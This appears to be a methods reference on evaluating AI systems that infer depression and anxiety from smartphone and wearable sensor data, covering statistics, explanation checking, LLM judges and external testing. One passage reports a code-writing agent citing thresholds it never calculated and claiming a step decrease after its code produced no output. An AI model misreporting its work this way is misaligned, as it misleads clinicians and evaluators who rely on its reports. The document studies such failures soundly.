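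The best remedy is a larger test set. If only one of the two methods is right for a quarter of the people, a test needs about 235 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 percentage points in accuracy, and about 1,200 to detect a difference of 4 points.

A team may prefer an open-weight model for privacy, but finding no significant difference between it and a commercial model in 40 people does not establish that the two are equally good. The team can decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up, say 5 points, and choose the open-weight model only if the entire confidence interval for the loss in accuracy is below that limit.

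### Many weeks from few people

The formulas above assume one result per person. Several windows from the same person are partly repeats, so an evaluator divides their number by the same factor as in the earlier calculation for PMData. Statisticians call this factor the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

With about 90 windows per person (m), the correlation between the results of two windows from the same person determines how much the 1,448 PMData windows are worth:

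| Correlation | Design effect | Worth in independent windows | Standard error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 264 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 77 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 32 | 6.8 |

Even a weak correlation between windows from the same person matters when each person contributes this many. With a correlation of 0.2, no amount of recording from the same 16 people would be worth more than 16/0.2, or 80, independent windows. The best PMData result in Wu and colleagues' test was 0.03 points better than always predicting the mean, and an evaluator would have to show that this lead holds across people. One simple way is to count the people for whom the method beats the mean. If it does so for 12 of the 16, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.08.

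The software package *evalci* (2026) can calculate such intervals from a table of individual results. Its description notes that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be over three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions because different wordings of one question are not independent. The equivalent in sensing studies is to resample whole people, because results from the same person are not independent.

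Fan and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 5,000 resamples of the pooled predictions, and do not mention resampling by person. Their 3,479 GLOBEM windows come from at most 550 enrolments, an average of at least six each. If each person contributed six windows and the differences between models had a within-person correlation of 0.4, the design effect would be 3 and standard errors would be 1.7 times as large. A p-value of 0.05 would then become about 0.26. The large gains over untuned models would easily remain significant after this correction, but the 3.1% improvement over the best conventional method on anxiety might not.

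### Picking the best of many configurations

The best score in a large table is usually partly luck. If 20 prompts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard errors above their shared true accuracy. With 124 people, that is about 8 points, almost the whole gap between 0.56 and 0.47. Prompts tested on the same people tend to be right and wrong about the same ones, which reduces the effect to about 6 points if the correlation between their results is 0.5.

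If a paper reports only its final prompt, readers can't tell how that prompt was chosen. Feng and colleagues used validation data to choose settings for their trained and fine-tuned models, but they don't describe doing the same for the best few-shot prompt. If they picked it by its test score, the language models' score of 0.44 is slightly too high. Choosing the prompt on one group of people and testing it once on another avoids this problem.

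Selection can also work against a new method. Ji and colleagues compare OAK-Mind with the best of the other methods in each column, and that method's score probably includes some luck. This makes the comparison stricter for OAK-Mind, but it does not offset any selection among their own prompts.

When a study tests many pairs of models, some will differ significantly by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so nine comparisons at the 5% level each need a p-value below 0.0056. OAK-Mind's lead would narrowly miss this threshold even in the case with the lowest p-value of the three possible cases, 0.007. Holm's method gives the same overall protection against false positives but uses a less strict threshold for each p-value after the smallest.

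Agreement between scores is also weaker evidence when the scores are not independent. OAK-Mind leads or ties on all 16 combinations of dataset, task and measure, but the four measures are calculated from the same predictions, and the depression and anxiety tasks use the same people.

### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

Publication is slower than model development. In their 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in their January 2026 paper. By May 2026, Fan and colleagues had reported results for GPT-5.0. OAK-Mind used GPT-5.4, the newest model among these studies.

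As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on predicting mental health from phone and wearable data. The closest recent papers cover wearable data more broadly. *OpenMHC* (July 2026) concerns foundation models for wearable data, and *WearableQA* (September 2026) is a benchmark for health reasoning. Newer models may handle long runs of numbers much better than those already tested, but nobody has measured whether this improves estimates of depression or anxiety, and even a more capable model cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded.

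A team can prepare for new models by keeping its test ready to run again with the same participants, prompts, scoring program and simple baselines. When a new model appears, the team runs the test on it and on one archived open-weight model. If the archived model's score has changed, something in the test has changed. If only the new model does better, the improvement is probably real, unless its training text included the test data. The team should also rerun the plain prompt, because a pipeline that helped GPT-5.4 may add nothing to a model that can already compare two fortnights of data in one step.

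## Checking the explanations that models write

A language model's reasons for a score may make a clinician or user trust the score more, so an evaluator has to test the reasons too. Wu and colleagues print two models' explanations of the GLOBEM record in which a student seems to have taken off the watch on day 11. The student reported no anxiety (a score of 0), but Qwen2.5-7B predicted 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted 2, and both wrote fluent reasons for their wrong scores.

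An explanation can fail in four ways, and each needs its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Are the cited numbers in the data? | Look up each value under the feature and day that the explanation gives |
| Is the described trend real? | Recalculate it from every day in the window |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Hide the score and ask a reader which score the text supports |
| Did the stated reasons produce the prediction? | Change a cited input and see whether the prediction moves |

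### Numbers, trends and conclusions

Qwen's explanation cites four values that all occur in the record, but it puts two of them on the wrong day. For example, it gives 139 minutes of sleep for day 2, but that value is from day 3. A program that only searched the record for "139" would miss this mistake.

Claude's explanation puts its values on the right days, and Wu and colleagues consider it well grounded. But it lists day 11 among the days with "notably reduced sleep minutes", although the record has no sleep value for that day. It also treats 920 steps followed by two missing days as a dramatic drop that might suggest withdrawal. A check of the numbers should therefore count it as an error when an explanation treats missing data as low values.

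Checking whether a trend is real requires data from the whole period. Qwen's explanation mentions that sleep efficiency fell from 93% to 89% on day 8, but it was 95% the next day. According to Claude's explanation, location entropy, a measure of how varied the student's whereabouts were, generally decreased over the fortnight. Wu and colleagues accept this as a real trend, but the values average 1.69 over the first three days and 0.96 over the other eleven, with little decline within those eleven days. The student's routine therefore narrowed once, around day 4, rather than gradually.

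To check the conclusion, the evaluator removes the predicted score and asks readers to choose a score from the explanation alone. Claude's explanation ends with "moderate anxiety levels", which fits its prediction of 2, so it would pass even though the student reported 0. Zheng and colleagues automated a similar check by training a classifier to predict each model's answer from the evidence in its analysis. The classifier predicted the model's answer correctly for 95% of ProMind-LLM's analyses, 97% of GPT-4o's and 83% of InternLM2-chat-7B's. These figures measure how well the evidence matches the answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

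Readers who check these explanations should also be able to answer that the data support no conclusion. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for explanations that imply more than the data can justify. In the study, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano explained students' unusual days from three datasets, including GLOBEM and College Experience. Across 14,922 explanations, the models often described the day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress or social withdrawal, without enough evidence. Giving the models more data did not reliably help. Telling them to stay within the evidence and acknowledge gaps reduced the overreach but did not eliminate it.

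### Testing whether the stated reasons mattered

A model's explanation can cite real numbers and reach a sensible conclusion even when the model based its prediction on something else. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, no checklist applied to the finished text can detect this, so the evaluator has to intervene.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) checked the explanations of six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. Bolla and colleagues then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%).

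The other concepts may still have affected the answers. If a question contains five clues to the same diagnosis, removing any one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all five. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance, because the models sometimes answered the same question differently when asked again. A test on sensing data therefore needs a control that repeats the question unchanged.

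The invented record from the start of this reference, in which sleep and steps fall in the second week while time at home rises, can show how this works. Suppose a model explains its depression score mainly by poor sleep and does not mention time at home. The evaluator runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the record | Average predicted score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 |
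| Original, run again | 3.5 |
| Second week's sleep replaced with the first week's | 3.5 |
| Second week's time at home replaced with the first week's | 2.4 |

Setting the sleep data back to normal changes the score no more than repeating the test does, but setting time at home back to normal lowers it by more than a point. The explanation is therefore misleading about what drove the prediction. If neither change had affected the score on its own, the evaluator would have to make both together, because abnormal values in either measure might be enough to produce the same score.

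*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests systems that work in steps by editing an intermediate product, such as a completed checklist, and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly. An evaluator could do the same with the sleep report in OAK-Mind. In Fan and colleagues' two-step method, the score comes from the written summary alone, but the summary could still be wrong about the data or contain sentences that don't affect the score.

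When an agent runs code, the evaluator can also compare its explanation with the log. Wu and colleagues traced ten PMData runs of the code-writing agent with Qwen2.5-14B. In eight, the agent used up the steps it was allowed and cited changes or thresholds it had never calculated. In one run, the agent tried the code four times and got no output, then reported a "significant decrease in steps" compared with the previous week and predicted a stress score of 4.

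Explanations may still be informative about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) claims that LLM self-explanations help predict model behavior. An evaluator can test this claim on sensing data by showing one group of people a record and the model's score, and showing a second group the explanation as well. Both groups then guess the model's score for an altered version of the record. If the second group guesses better, the explanation contains accurate information about how the model behaves.

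### The explanation task in BALMS

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so Wu and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, as a judge. For each window it received the sensor data, the reported score, the predicted score and the explanation. It first looked for six kinds of reasoning about time:

| Kind | What a correct explanation does |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Connects a phrase such as "the last three days" to the right days |
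| Slicing | Compares the right periods, such as early and late in the week |
| Difference | Gets the size of a change right |
| Lag | Identifies a delayed effect, such as low mood two days after little activity |
| Structure | Recognises peaks, turning points or clusters of missing data |
| Interaction | Considers several measures together, such as poor sleep and few steps |

The judge marked each kind as correct, incorrect or not used, with no penalty for leaving one out. A model that makes only one comparison in 100 explanations therefore has perfect accuracy on comparisons if that one is correct. For this reason, Wu and colleagues also report how often each kind is both present and correct.

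The smaller open-weight models wrote fluently but seldom compared periods correctly. Those without special training in reasoning hardly ever used alignment or structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently used all six kinds and had the highest overall quality.

The judge also rated general quality from 1 to 5. "Faithfulness" here means the prediction follows from the reasoning, and "evidence" means the cited facts are in the data. The table gives the open-weight models' ratings on GLOBEM and each system's error in predicting anxiety when it reasoned step by step.

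| Backbone and system | Faithfulness | Evidence | Clarity | Overall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.79 | 4.11 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 3.92 | 3.24 | 4.55 | 3.96 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 4.07 | 3.50 | 4.71 | 4.13 | 1.54 |
| Mistral-7B, plain prompt | 3.08 | 4.61 | 4.65 | 4.06 | 2.00 |
| Mistral-7B, retrieval | 1.46 | 4.03 | 4.70 | 3.81 | 2.58 |
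| Mistral-7B, code | 2.98 | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.59 | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain prompt | 4.14 | 4.77 | 4.86 | 4.25 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, retrieval | 4.03 | 4.00 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, code | 4.28 | 3.63 | 4.74 | 4.28 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, plain prompt | 4.11 | 4.58 | 4.36 | 4.23 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, retrieval | 4.13 | 4.60 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, code | 4.18 | 4.75 | 4.42 | 4.35 | 1.29 |

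Mistral had the largest errors and mostly the lowest overall ratings, so the ratings can detect some very poor systems. But for each of the other three backbones, the code-writing agent had both the highest overall rating and the largest error. Mistral with retrieval was rated 3.81 overall but only 1.46 for faithfulness, meaning that its predictions usually contradicted its reasoning. Reporting only the overall rating would hide this. Every system in the table was rated 5.0 for safety, so the safety rating could not distinguish between them.

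### When a language model is the judge

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge does not replace expert evaluation. They gave it the reported score, which could raise its ratings for explanations of correct predictions, although they instructed it to ignore correctness when rating faithfulness. Rating a sample again without the reported score would show whether the score affects the ratings.

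*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that model judges can also be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. Bias towards their own output is less of a concern in BALMS, because none of its five backbones is a Llama model.

Evidence on how well such judges agree with people is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring rules and models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. In mental health, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a study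 that found very little agreement with human raters, possibly because the study used a ten-point scale and broad criteria.

Evaluators should therefore compare an LLM judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings on the same kind of explanation, one criterion at a time. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separately measures whether the judge ranks responses in the same order as the experts, whether its scores match theirs, and whether it is systematically more lenient than they are. A lenient judge can still rank systems correctly, but its scores can't establish that any of them is good enough.

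Two clinicians could each rate the same 100 explanations without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The evaluator can then compare the judge's agreement with the clinicians to their agreement with each other. The evaluator can also plant errors in the explanations, such as moving a cited value to the wrong day or describing missing sleep data as short sleep. If the judge's evidence rating does not fall, the judge is not checking the data closely enough.

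### Why coherent reasoning says little about correctness

Human experts can also approve the reasoning behind a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues asked experts to review ProMind-LLM's reasoning in 50 cases that the model had classified correctly and 50 that it had misclassified. The experts judged whether each step was logical and consistent with mental health knowledge. They found the reasoning coherent in 47 of the correct cases (94%) and 44 of the wrong ones (88%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

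Even if the two percentages are exact, coherence hardly helps a user decide whether to trust an answer. ProMind-LLM was right in about 86% of cases on GLOBEM. In 1,000 cases, the reasoning would be coherent for about 807 correct answers and 124 wrong ones. Answers with coherent reasoning would therefore be right 87% of the time, compared with 86% for all answers.

A model's reasoning can be coherent but wrong because it misreads the data or overlooks another cause. In one type of error that Zheng and colleagues describe, the model attributed tiredness to sadness and overlooked the person's frequent exercise. An expert who does not check the activity record may find each step plausible. Zheng and colleagues call the review preliminary and do not report how many experts took part or whether the experts knew which answers were wrong.

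### Expert ratings of LENS

In *LENS*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) tested a system whose main output is a written account of a person's symptoms. For 90 days, 258 adults with major depression wore a watch and answered questions about their symptoms three times a day. A language model turned the answers into short narratives. Xu and colleagues then trained LENS, which combines a sensor encoder with Qwen2.5-14B, to write such narratives from about four hours of sensor data.

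In the expert study, 13 people, including six psychologists and five therapists, rated 117 narratives. Three of the 13 were only slightly familiar with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Each rated nine narratives, three from LENS and three from each of two comparison systems, one given the sensor data as text and the other as plots. A table beside each narrative listed 12 symptoms as the person it described had reported them. The experts marked whether the narrative mentioned each symptom and stated its severity correctly, and Xu and colleagues converted the counts to a five-level scale. The experts also rated clinical utility and language from 1 to 5.

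| Rating | LENS | Data as text | Data as plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 4.23 | 2.97 | 4.46 |
| Accuracy of severity | 2.61 | 1.53 | 2.69 |
| Clinical utility | 3.25 | 1.84 | 2.94 |
| Language cohesion | 3.82 | 2.23 | 3.71 |

(The paper swaps the labels for utility and cohesion between its two comparisons. The table follows the comparison with text.)

LENS was clearly better than the text system and not significantly different from the plot system, which used a model more than twice as large. But the ratings for comprehensiveness and accuracy differ sharply. A comprehensiveness rating of 4 means that a narrative mentioned 8 to 11 of the 12 symptoms. An accuracy rating of 2 means that it got 3 to 5 severities right, and a rating of 3 means 6 or 7. The typical LENS narrative therefore mentioned most symptoms but got the severity of only about half of them right, while its language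 scored 3.82.

The paper describes comparing 13 averages, one per expert, but the published test statistics fit 39 pairs of ratings, three per expert. Treating an expert's three ratings as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The lead over the text system is large enough, though, that it would probably still be significant if the test compared the averages.

The experts did not see the sensor data, so their ratings can't show whether the data supported the narratives. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving LENS sensor data from the wrong participants. The narratives' score for agreement with reported symptoms fell from 0.601 to 0.480, while the measures of language hardly changed. This drop is evidence that LENS uses the sensor data. However, the score with another person's data was still 80% of the original, probably because many symptoms are common in this group.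 For example, participants reported at least some fatigue in 89% of their answers, so a narrative that mentions tiredness will usually be right. Comparing LENS with a fixed narrative of the group's most typical symptoms would show how much of the score is achievable without sensor data.

### Summaries for clinicians

The case for valuing a model's text more than its score goes back to *From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024). The researchers first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 a student's GLOBEM data from a 28-day window and asked whether the student was depressed. They tested 90 windows, half of them positive, and left out students with PHQ-4 totals from 1 to 5, which made the task easier. PaLM 2 did best, with 55 correct answers (61.1%), but the 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 71% makes this barely distinguishable from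 guessing. Adding the official criteria for depression to the prompt led GPT-4 to classify 89 of the 90 windows as depressed.

Englhardt and colleagues considered this accuracy far too low for screening, but noticed that the models often described the data well. They had 15 people, who weren't required to have mental health expertise, check 480 responses from four models against the data, ignoring any conclusions about health. About a quarter of GPT-4's responses contained at least one wrong number.

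In later interviews, eight mental health professionals looked at plots of one person's data and questioned GPT-4 about it. They were most interested in exploring the data with a patient, for example to look for triggers of panic attacks. They also liked having specific dates to ask about, such as nights with little sleep. They did not want diagnostic labels, and one thought questions for the therapist would do less harm than conclusions.

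The clinicians were concerned about privacy and the difficulty of obtaining informed consent. One could imagine relying on GPT-4's answer before a session instead of studying the data. Another worried about missing causes that the data don't capture, such as family conflict. The clinicians often noticed GPT-4's errors during the interviews, but Englhardt and colleagues caution that errors may be harder to notice while talking to a patient.

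The argument for summaries is strongest when they only describe the data. A clinician can check "slept less than six hours on four of the last five nights" against a chart and ask the patient what happened, and neither step requires the model to recognise depression. Ordinary software could calculate the figures, leaving the model only to put them into words. A summary that ends with "moderate anxiety" is much harder to justify, because it still classifies the patient, with the same error rate but more persuasive wording.

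None of these studies measured whether a fluent summary makes clinicians accept wrong conclusions. An experiment could give clinicians charts alone, charts with a summary that reaches the right conclusion, or charts with one that reaches the wrong conclusion. If clinicians assessed 70% of cases correctly with charts alone, 78% with a right summary and 50% with a wrong one, a right summary would raise accuracy by 8 points and a wrong one would lower it by 20. Summaries would then improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about 29% of their conclusions were wrong. PaLM 2 was wrong in 39% of cases, so at these hypothetical rates its conclusions would have lowered clinicians' accuracy.

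## Testing on other populations, devices and years

Most published results for these models come from university students. A clinic's patients may be older and more severely ill, with different phones and daily routines. An external test measures how much a model's performance changes on data from a setting that was not used to develop it.

### What can change

Studies often cover a narrower group than their titles suggest. Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data*, report an F1 of 0.744 for 28 students at one US university. They accepted only Android users aged 18 to 22 and excluded parents, married people and anyone who currently met the criteria for depression. They wanted results that would apply to college students in general, but many students own iPhones and some are already depressed.

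Precision changes when the condition is more or less common in the new group, and the severity of the condition matters too. Borelli and colleagues set their cutoff between scores of 4 and 5 on the nine-question PHQ-9, which separates minimal symptoms from mild ones. Nearly every patient in a depression clinic would score above that cutoff. The clinic needs to tell moderate symptoms from severe ones, and a good result at the lower cutoff is no evidence that a model can do so.

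The same measurement can also mean different things in different populations. In the invented record from the start of this reference, time at home rises from 13 to 19 hours a day. For a student in term, this could mean missed classes and fewer evenings out, and depression is one plausible reason. For a nurse on night shifts, the feature may not measure time at home. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines home as the place where a person most often is between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If the nurse works most nights, software using this definition will label the hospital as her home, and her "time at home" will fall when she calls in sick.

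Nearly everyone stays home during a lockdown. Suppose that in an ordinary term, students with depressive symptoms spend an average of 17 hours a day at home and other students spend 14, with a standard deviation of 3 hours in each group. In lockdown, the averages rise to 21 and 20.5 hours, and the standard deviation falls to 1.5. A simple rule flags anyone who spends more than 16 hours a day at home.

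| Period | Students with symptoms flagged | Other students flagged | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary term | 63% | 25% | 0.76 |
| Lockdown | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0.59 |

Raising the cut-off to 20.75 hours would stop the rule from flagging everyone, but it would still flag 57% of students with symptoms and 43% of the others. A new threshold can correct for a general rise in time at home, but the difference between the groups has mostly disappeared, so no threshold would separate them well.

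A change of device or software can alter the measurements even when behaviour stays the same. A watch counts steps that a phone left on a desk misses, and a software update may change how a watch detects sleep. Gaps in the data can also help to predict symptoms on one device but not on another. The review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* includes a schizophrenia study in which measures of data quality, such as how complete the accelerometer data were, helped to predict later symptom scores. A model that relied on these measures could fail when someone changes phones.

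### GLOBEM's test across universities and years

Systematic testing of these changes began with the GLOBEM benchmark. Xu and colleagues combined four datasets, collected at two US universities in the springs of 2018 and 2019. One university contributed 155 students in 2018 and 218 in 2019, and the other contributed 93 and 152, for a total of 534 different people. A model had to use 28 days of location, phone use, activity and sleep data to determine whether a student had at least mild depressive symptoms.

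The benchmark contains 19 algorithms. Nine come from earlier depression studies, eight are general techniques for making models work on unfamiliar data, and Xu and colleagues designed the other two. One of those two, Reorder, cuts each 28-day record into ten pieces and shuffles them. It trains a model to detect depression and restore the original order at the same time, which forces the model to learn how one day's behaviour leads into the next.

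Xu and colleagues first tested the nine earlier methods within each dataset, on students who were not in the training data. Balanced accuracy averaged 16 percentage points below the originally published results for end-of-term depression and 23 points below for weekly depression. Missing inputs may explain some of this gap, because the benchmark uses only features available at both universities, which excludes call logs, Bluetooth and audio.

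The next test trained each method on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. The best of the earlier methods fell from a balanced accuracy of 58.8% within datasets to 52.0% across them, where guessing gives 50%. Reorder did best, with 55.2%. The table gives the highest area under the ROC curve in each kind of test:

| Test data | Best method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset left out of training | Reorder | 0.575 |
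| The other university | An earlier personalised method | 0.531 |
| The other year | Reorder | 0.542 |
| The same students in the other year | Reorder | 0.616 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals may be the most important obstacle, because results were clearly better when the people stayed the same and only the year changed. Another experiment supports this. A simple model trained on ten records per student matched 87% of new records to the correct student out of 534. Normalising the features against each person's usual values reduced this to 51%, still far above the 0.2% expected by chance.

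However, the models may have scored better on returning students simply by recognising them, and there were only 81 of these students.

Individual differences cannot be the whole explanation either, because the within-dataset tests already used new people, and the best earlier method still lost almost seven more points when the dataset changed. Something about the university, year or equipment must also have contributed. Students at one university wore Fitbits, while the team at the other inferred sleep and activity from phone sensors, so changing the university also changed the device. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could ask 30 people to use both systems for the same two weeks. Any difference between a model's two predictions for one person would then come from the equipment.

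In all four datasets, students with more depressive symptoms slept less and unlocked their phones more often. But a relationship can have the same direction in every dataset and still be too weak to identify which individuals are depressed.

### Location data from students and a national sample

Müller and colleagues compared 57 students at one university with 5,262 people across the United States. Both groups used MindDoc, an Android app that asks about mood and symptoms and produces a depression assessment after two weeks. The researchers calculated 170 features from each person's location data, such as distance travelled and time at home, and trained models to identify people with at least mild depression. These are the areas under the ROC curve for logistic regression, the best of the three methods they tried:

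| Input | Students | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic details | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the national sample, demographic details such as age and gender were slightly more informative than two weeks of location data.

Müller and colleagues trained a separate model for each sample, so they did not test a student model on other people. The national model had thousands of training examples from the same population the researchers tested it on, so a lack of local training data can't explain its weak result.

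To test whether the national sample mixed too many kinds of people, Müller and colleagues divided it by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and whether people lived in a rural area, and by pairs of these characteristics. They applied the national model to 197 such groups of at least 50 people, and on average it did no worse on small groups than on large ones. Only rural groups repeatedly had some of the lowest results. Training a separate model for each group did not help, with areas under the curve ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaging 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either.

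Müller and colleagues suggest that movement is more informative among students because they share a campus and its routines. Other people may stay at home to look after children, to work or to recover from flu, and location data alone cannot distinguish these reasons from depression.

The student result is also less certain than the published margin of ±0.03 implies, because that margin comes from repeatedly dividing the same 57 students into training and test groups. If half of them had symptoms, a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the small sample would be roughly 0.71 to 0.93. That is still well above 0.57, but the two samples differed in period as well as population. The students took part in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed US campuses, whereas data collection for the national sample ended that February.

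The national sample isn't typical of the country either. Everyone in it had chosen to install a mood-tracking app, 69% were women, and only 11% were over 35. The results therefore provide little evidence about older people.

A reader may see only the higher number for Müller and colleagues' study, 82%. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of studies of undergraduates, gives that number but attributes it to a random forest, although it came from logistic regression. The review rates the quality of evidence as very low in every study it covers.

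There is less evidence from older adults. *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition* found a correlation of 0.39 between older adults' movement patterns and depression, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging from the published correlations and p-values, the sample had only about 35 people.

Results from patients can look much stronger. *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of digital models of patients, cites a study of 183 people with major depression in which sensor data predicted severity up to three weeks ahead and explained at least 80% of the variance. An evaluator would have to compare this result with DeMasi and colleagues' simple baseline, which predicts each person's usual score, before treating it as evidence that sensors detect change.

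### Language models tested on patients

Few studies have tested language models on sensing data from patients. One is *Digital phenotyping with large language models to detect depressive state changes in patients* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, who studied people experiencing major depressive episodes. Their model compares two fortnights of data to determine whether a person's depression has changed. According to Ji and colleagues, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both did better than the conventional methods in that study. Both approaches learn from labelled examples, so the result supports using a language model where such examples exist, but it does not establish that the model would work for patients elsewhere.

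Ji and colleagues adapted a zero-shot prompt by Yuan and colleagues for use with students. For changes in depression, its balanced accuracy was 0.30 on GLOBEM and 0.42 on College Experience. Always giving the same answer would score 0.33. The adaptation changed the population and also left out the original system's examples and fine-tuning, so these scores are not a fair measure of how well that system transfers.

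Two other projects involve clinical groups. *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents*, an article from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, describes a pilot study that used phones and ChatGPT to help assess adolescents in behavioural therapy for depression. LENS, which writes accounts of symptoms, was trained on data from 258 adults with major depression and tested within the same study. Both projects extend the evidence beyond ordinary students, but a result from one clinical group can't show whether a model works equally well in another.

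Results by subgroup are also scarce. Ji and colleagues report performance by dataset and task, but not by age, sex or ethnicity, and their test sets are too small for a reliable breakdown by these groups. Their College Experience test included 40 people, so accuracy measured on half of them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Whether zero-shot models avoid the problem

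A conventional model can learn patterns specific to the students in its training data, such as a link between depression and missed Friday classes. A zero-shot model avoids this part of the transfer problem, though not all of it, because it has not been trained on a cohort that it could overfit to.

OAK-Mind's prompts still contain assumptions about how people behave. The depression prompt includes the statement that easing symptoms may appear as modest increases in phone interaction, but in the GLOBEM benchmark, students with more depressive symptoms unlocked their phones more often. The statement may be right for people who withdraw from friends but not for those who scroll all night. The prompts also treat slightly more outings as a possible sign of improvement. For someone with bipolar disorder, more movement could instead mark the start of a manic episode, and *Digital phenotyping for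 mental health conditions* includes a study that linked greater mobility to manic symptoms.

Zero-shot models also show no clear advantage in direct comparisons. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3 model only on College Experience, then tested it on GLOBEM, which covers a different group of students. Its average error was 0.05 points higher for anxiety and 0.21 points higher for depression than after fine-tuning on GLOBEM itself, but it still did better than GPT-5.0 without examples.

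However, training on a very different dataset can worsen a model's performance, as happened when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on PMData and tested it on depression in GLOBEM. A zero-shot model may therefore be safer when the only available training data come from very different people or concern a different task.

### Running on several datasets and performing equally well

A language model's ability to accept data from different sensors makes it easy to run in a new setting, but it doesn't make the predictions equally good there. The balanced accuracies from Ji and colleagues show how much one method can vary:

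| Zero-shot method | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adapted from Kim and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Prompt adapted from Yuan and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In three of the four columns, the two adapted prompts did no better, or barely better, than always giving the same answer. OAK-Mind beat that baseline in all four, which is evidence that it can work on more than one student dataset, but not that it works equally well on both. One test had 124 people and the other had 40, so the true difference in its depression results could be anywhere from about 13 points in favour of College Experience to 23 points in favour of GLOBEM.

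A model can also get similar scores on two datasets but perform unequally, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B with a plain prompt had a lower error on PMData than on GLOBEM. But compared with always predicting the mean, its error was 0.14 points higher on PMData and 0.06 points higher on GLOBEM. Evaluators should compare the model with the same simple rules at every site and report the difference.

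### A protocol for an external test

Before looking at data from the new population, device or year, the team freezes the model version, the prompt, the features, the handling of missing data and the threshold for flagging people. It also writes down the lowest performance it would accept. For a zero-shot system, rewording even one sentence of the prompt counts as a change.

In one GLOBEM experiment, Xu and colleagues used the test data to choose when to stop training. The balanced accuracy of Clustering, one of their new methods, rose by 8.5 points to 59.5%, which would have made it the best method in the benchmark. They present this figure only as an upper limit, because a team would not have the test labels when it first used the model.

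**2. Test at an untouched site and in a later year.** The new site should have had no role in choosing the prompt or the features, and its data should come from after the development period. If the team can also test the old site in the later year and the new site in the earlier one, it can see which change matters more. These areas under the ROC curve are invented:

| Site | Development period | Later year |
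|---|---|---|
| Original site, new people | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| New site | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In this example, moving to the later year lowers performance by 0.02, and moving to the new site lowers it by 0.11. The team should therefore look for differences in patients, devices and routines between the sites before considering the age of the model. If a provider withdraws a commercial model before the later data are ready, the team has to restart the test with its replacement.

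**3. Evaluations should report results for each subgroup.** These should include the groups most likely to differ in the new setting, such as older people, shift workers, rural residents and users of each phone system. An overall figure can hide a serious failure in one group. If a model finds 70 of 80 depressed people under 40 but only 8 of 20 over 60, its recall is 78% overall but 40% for the older group.

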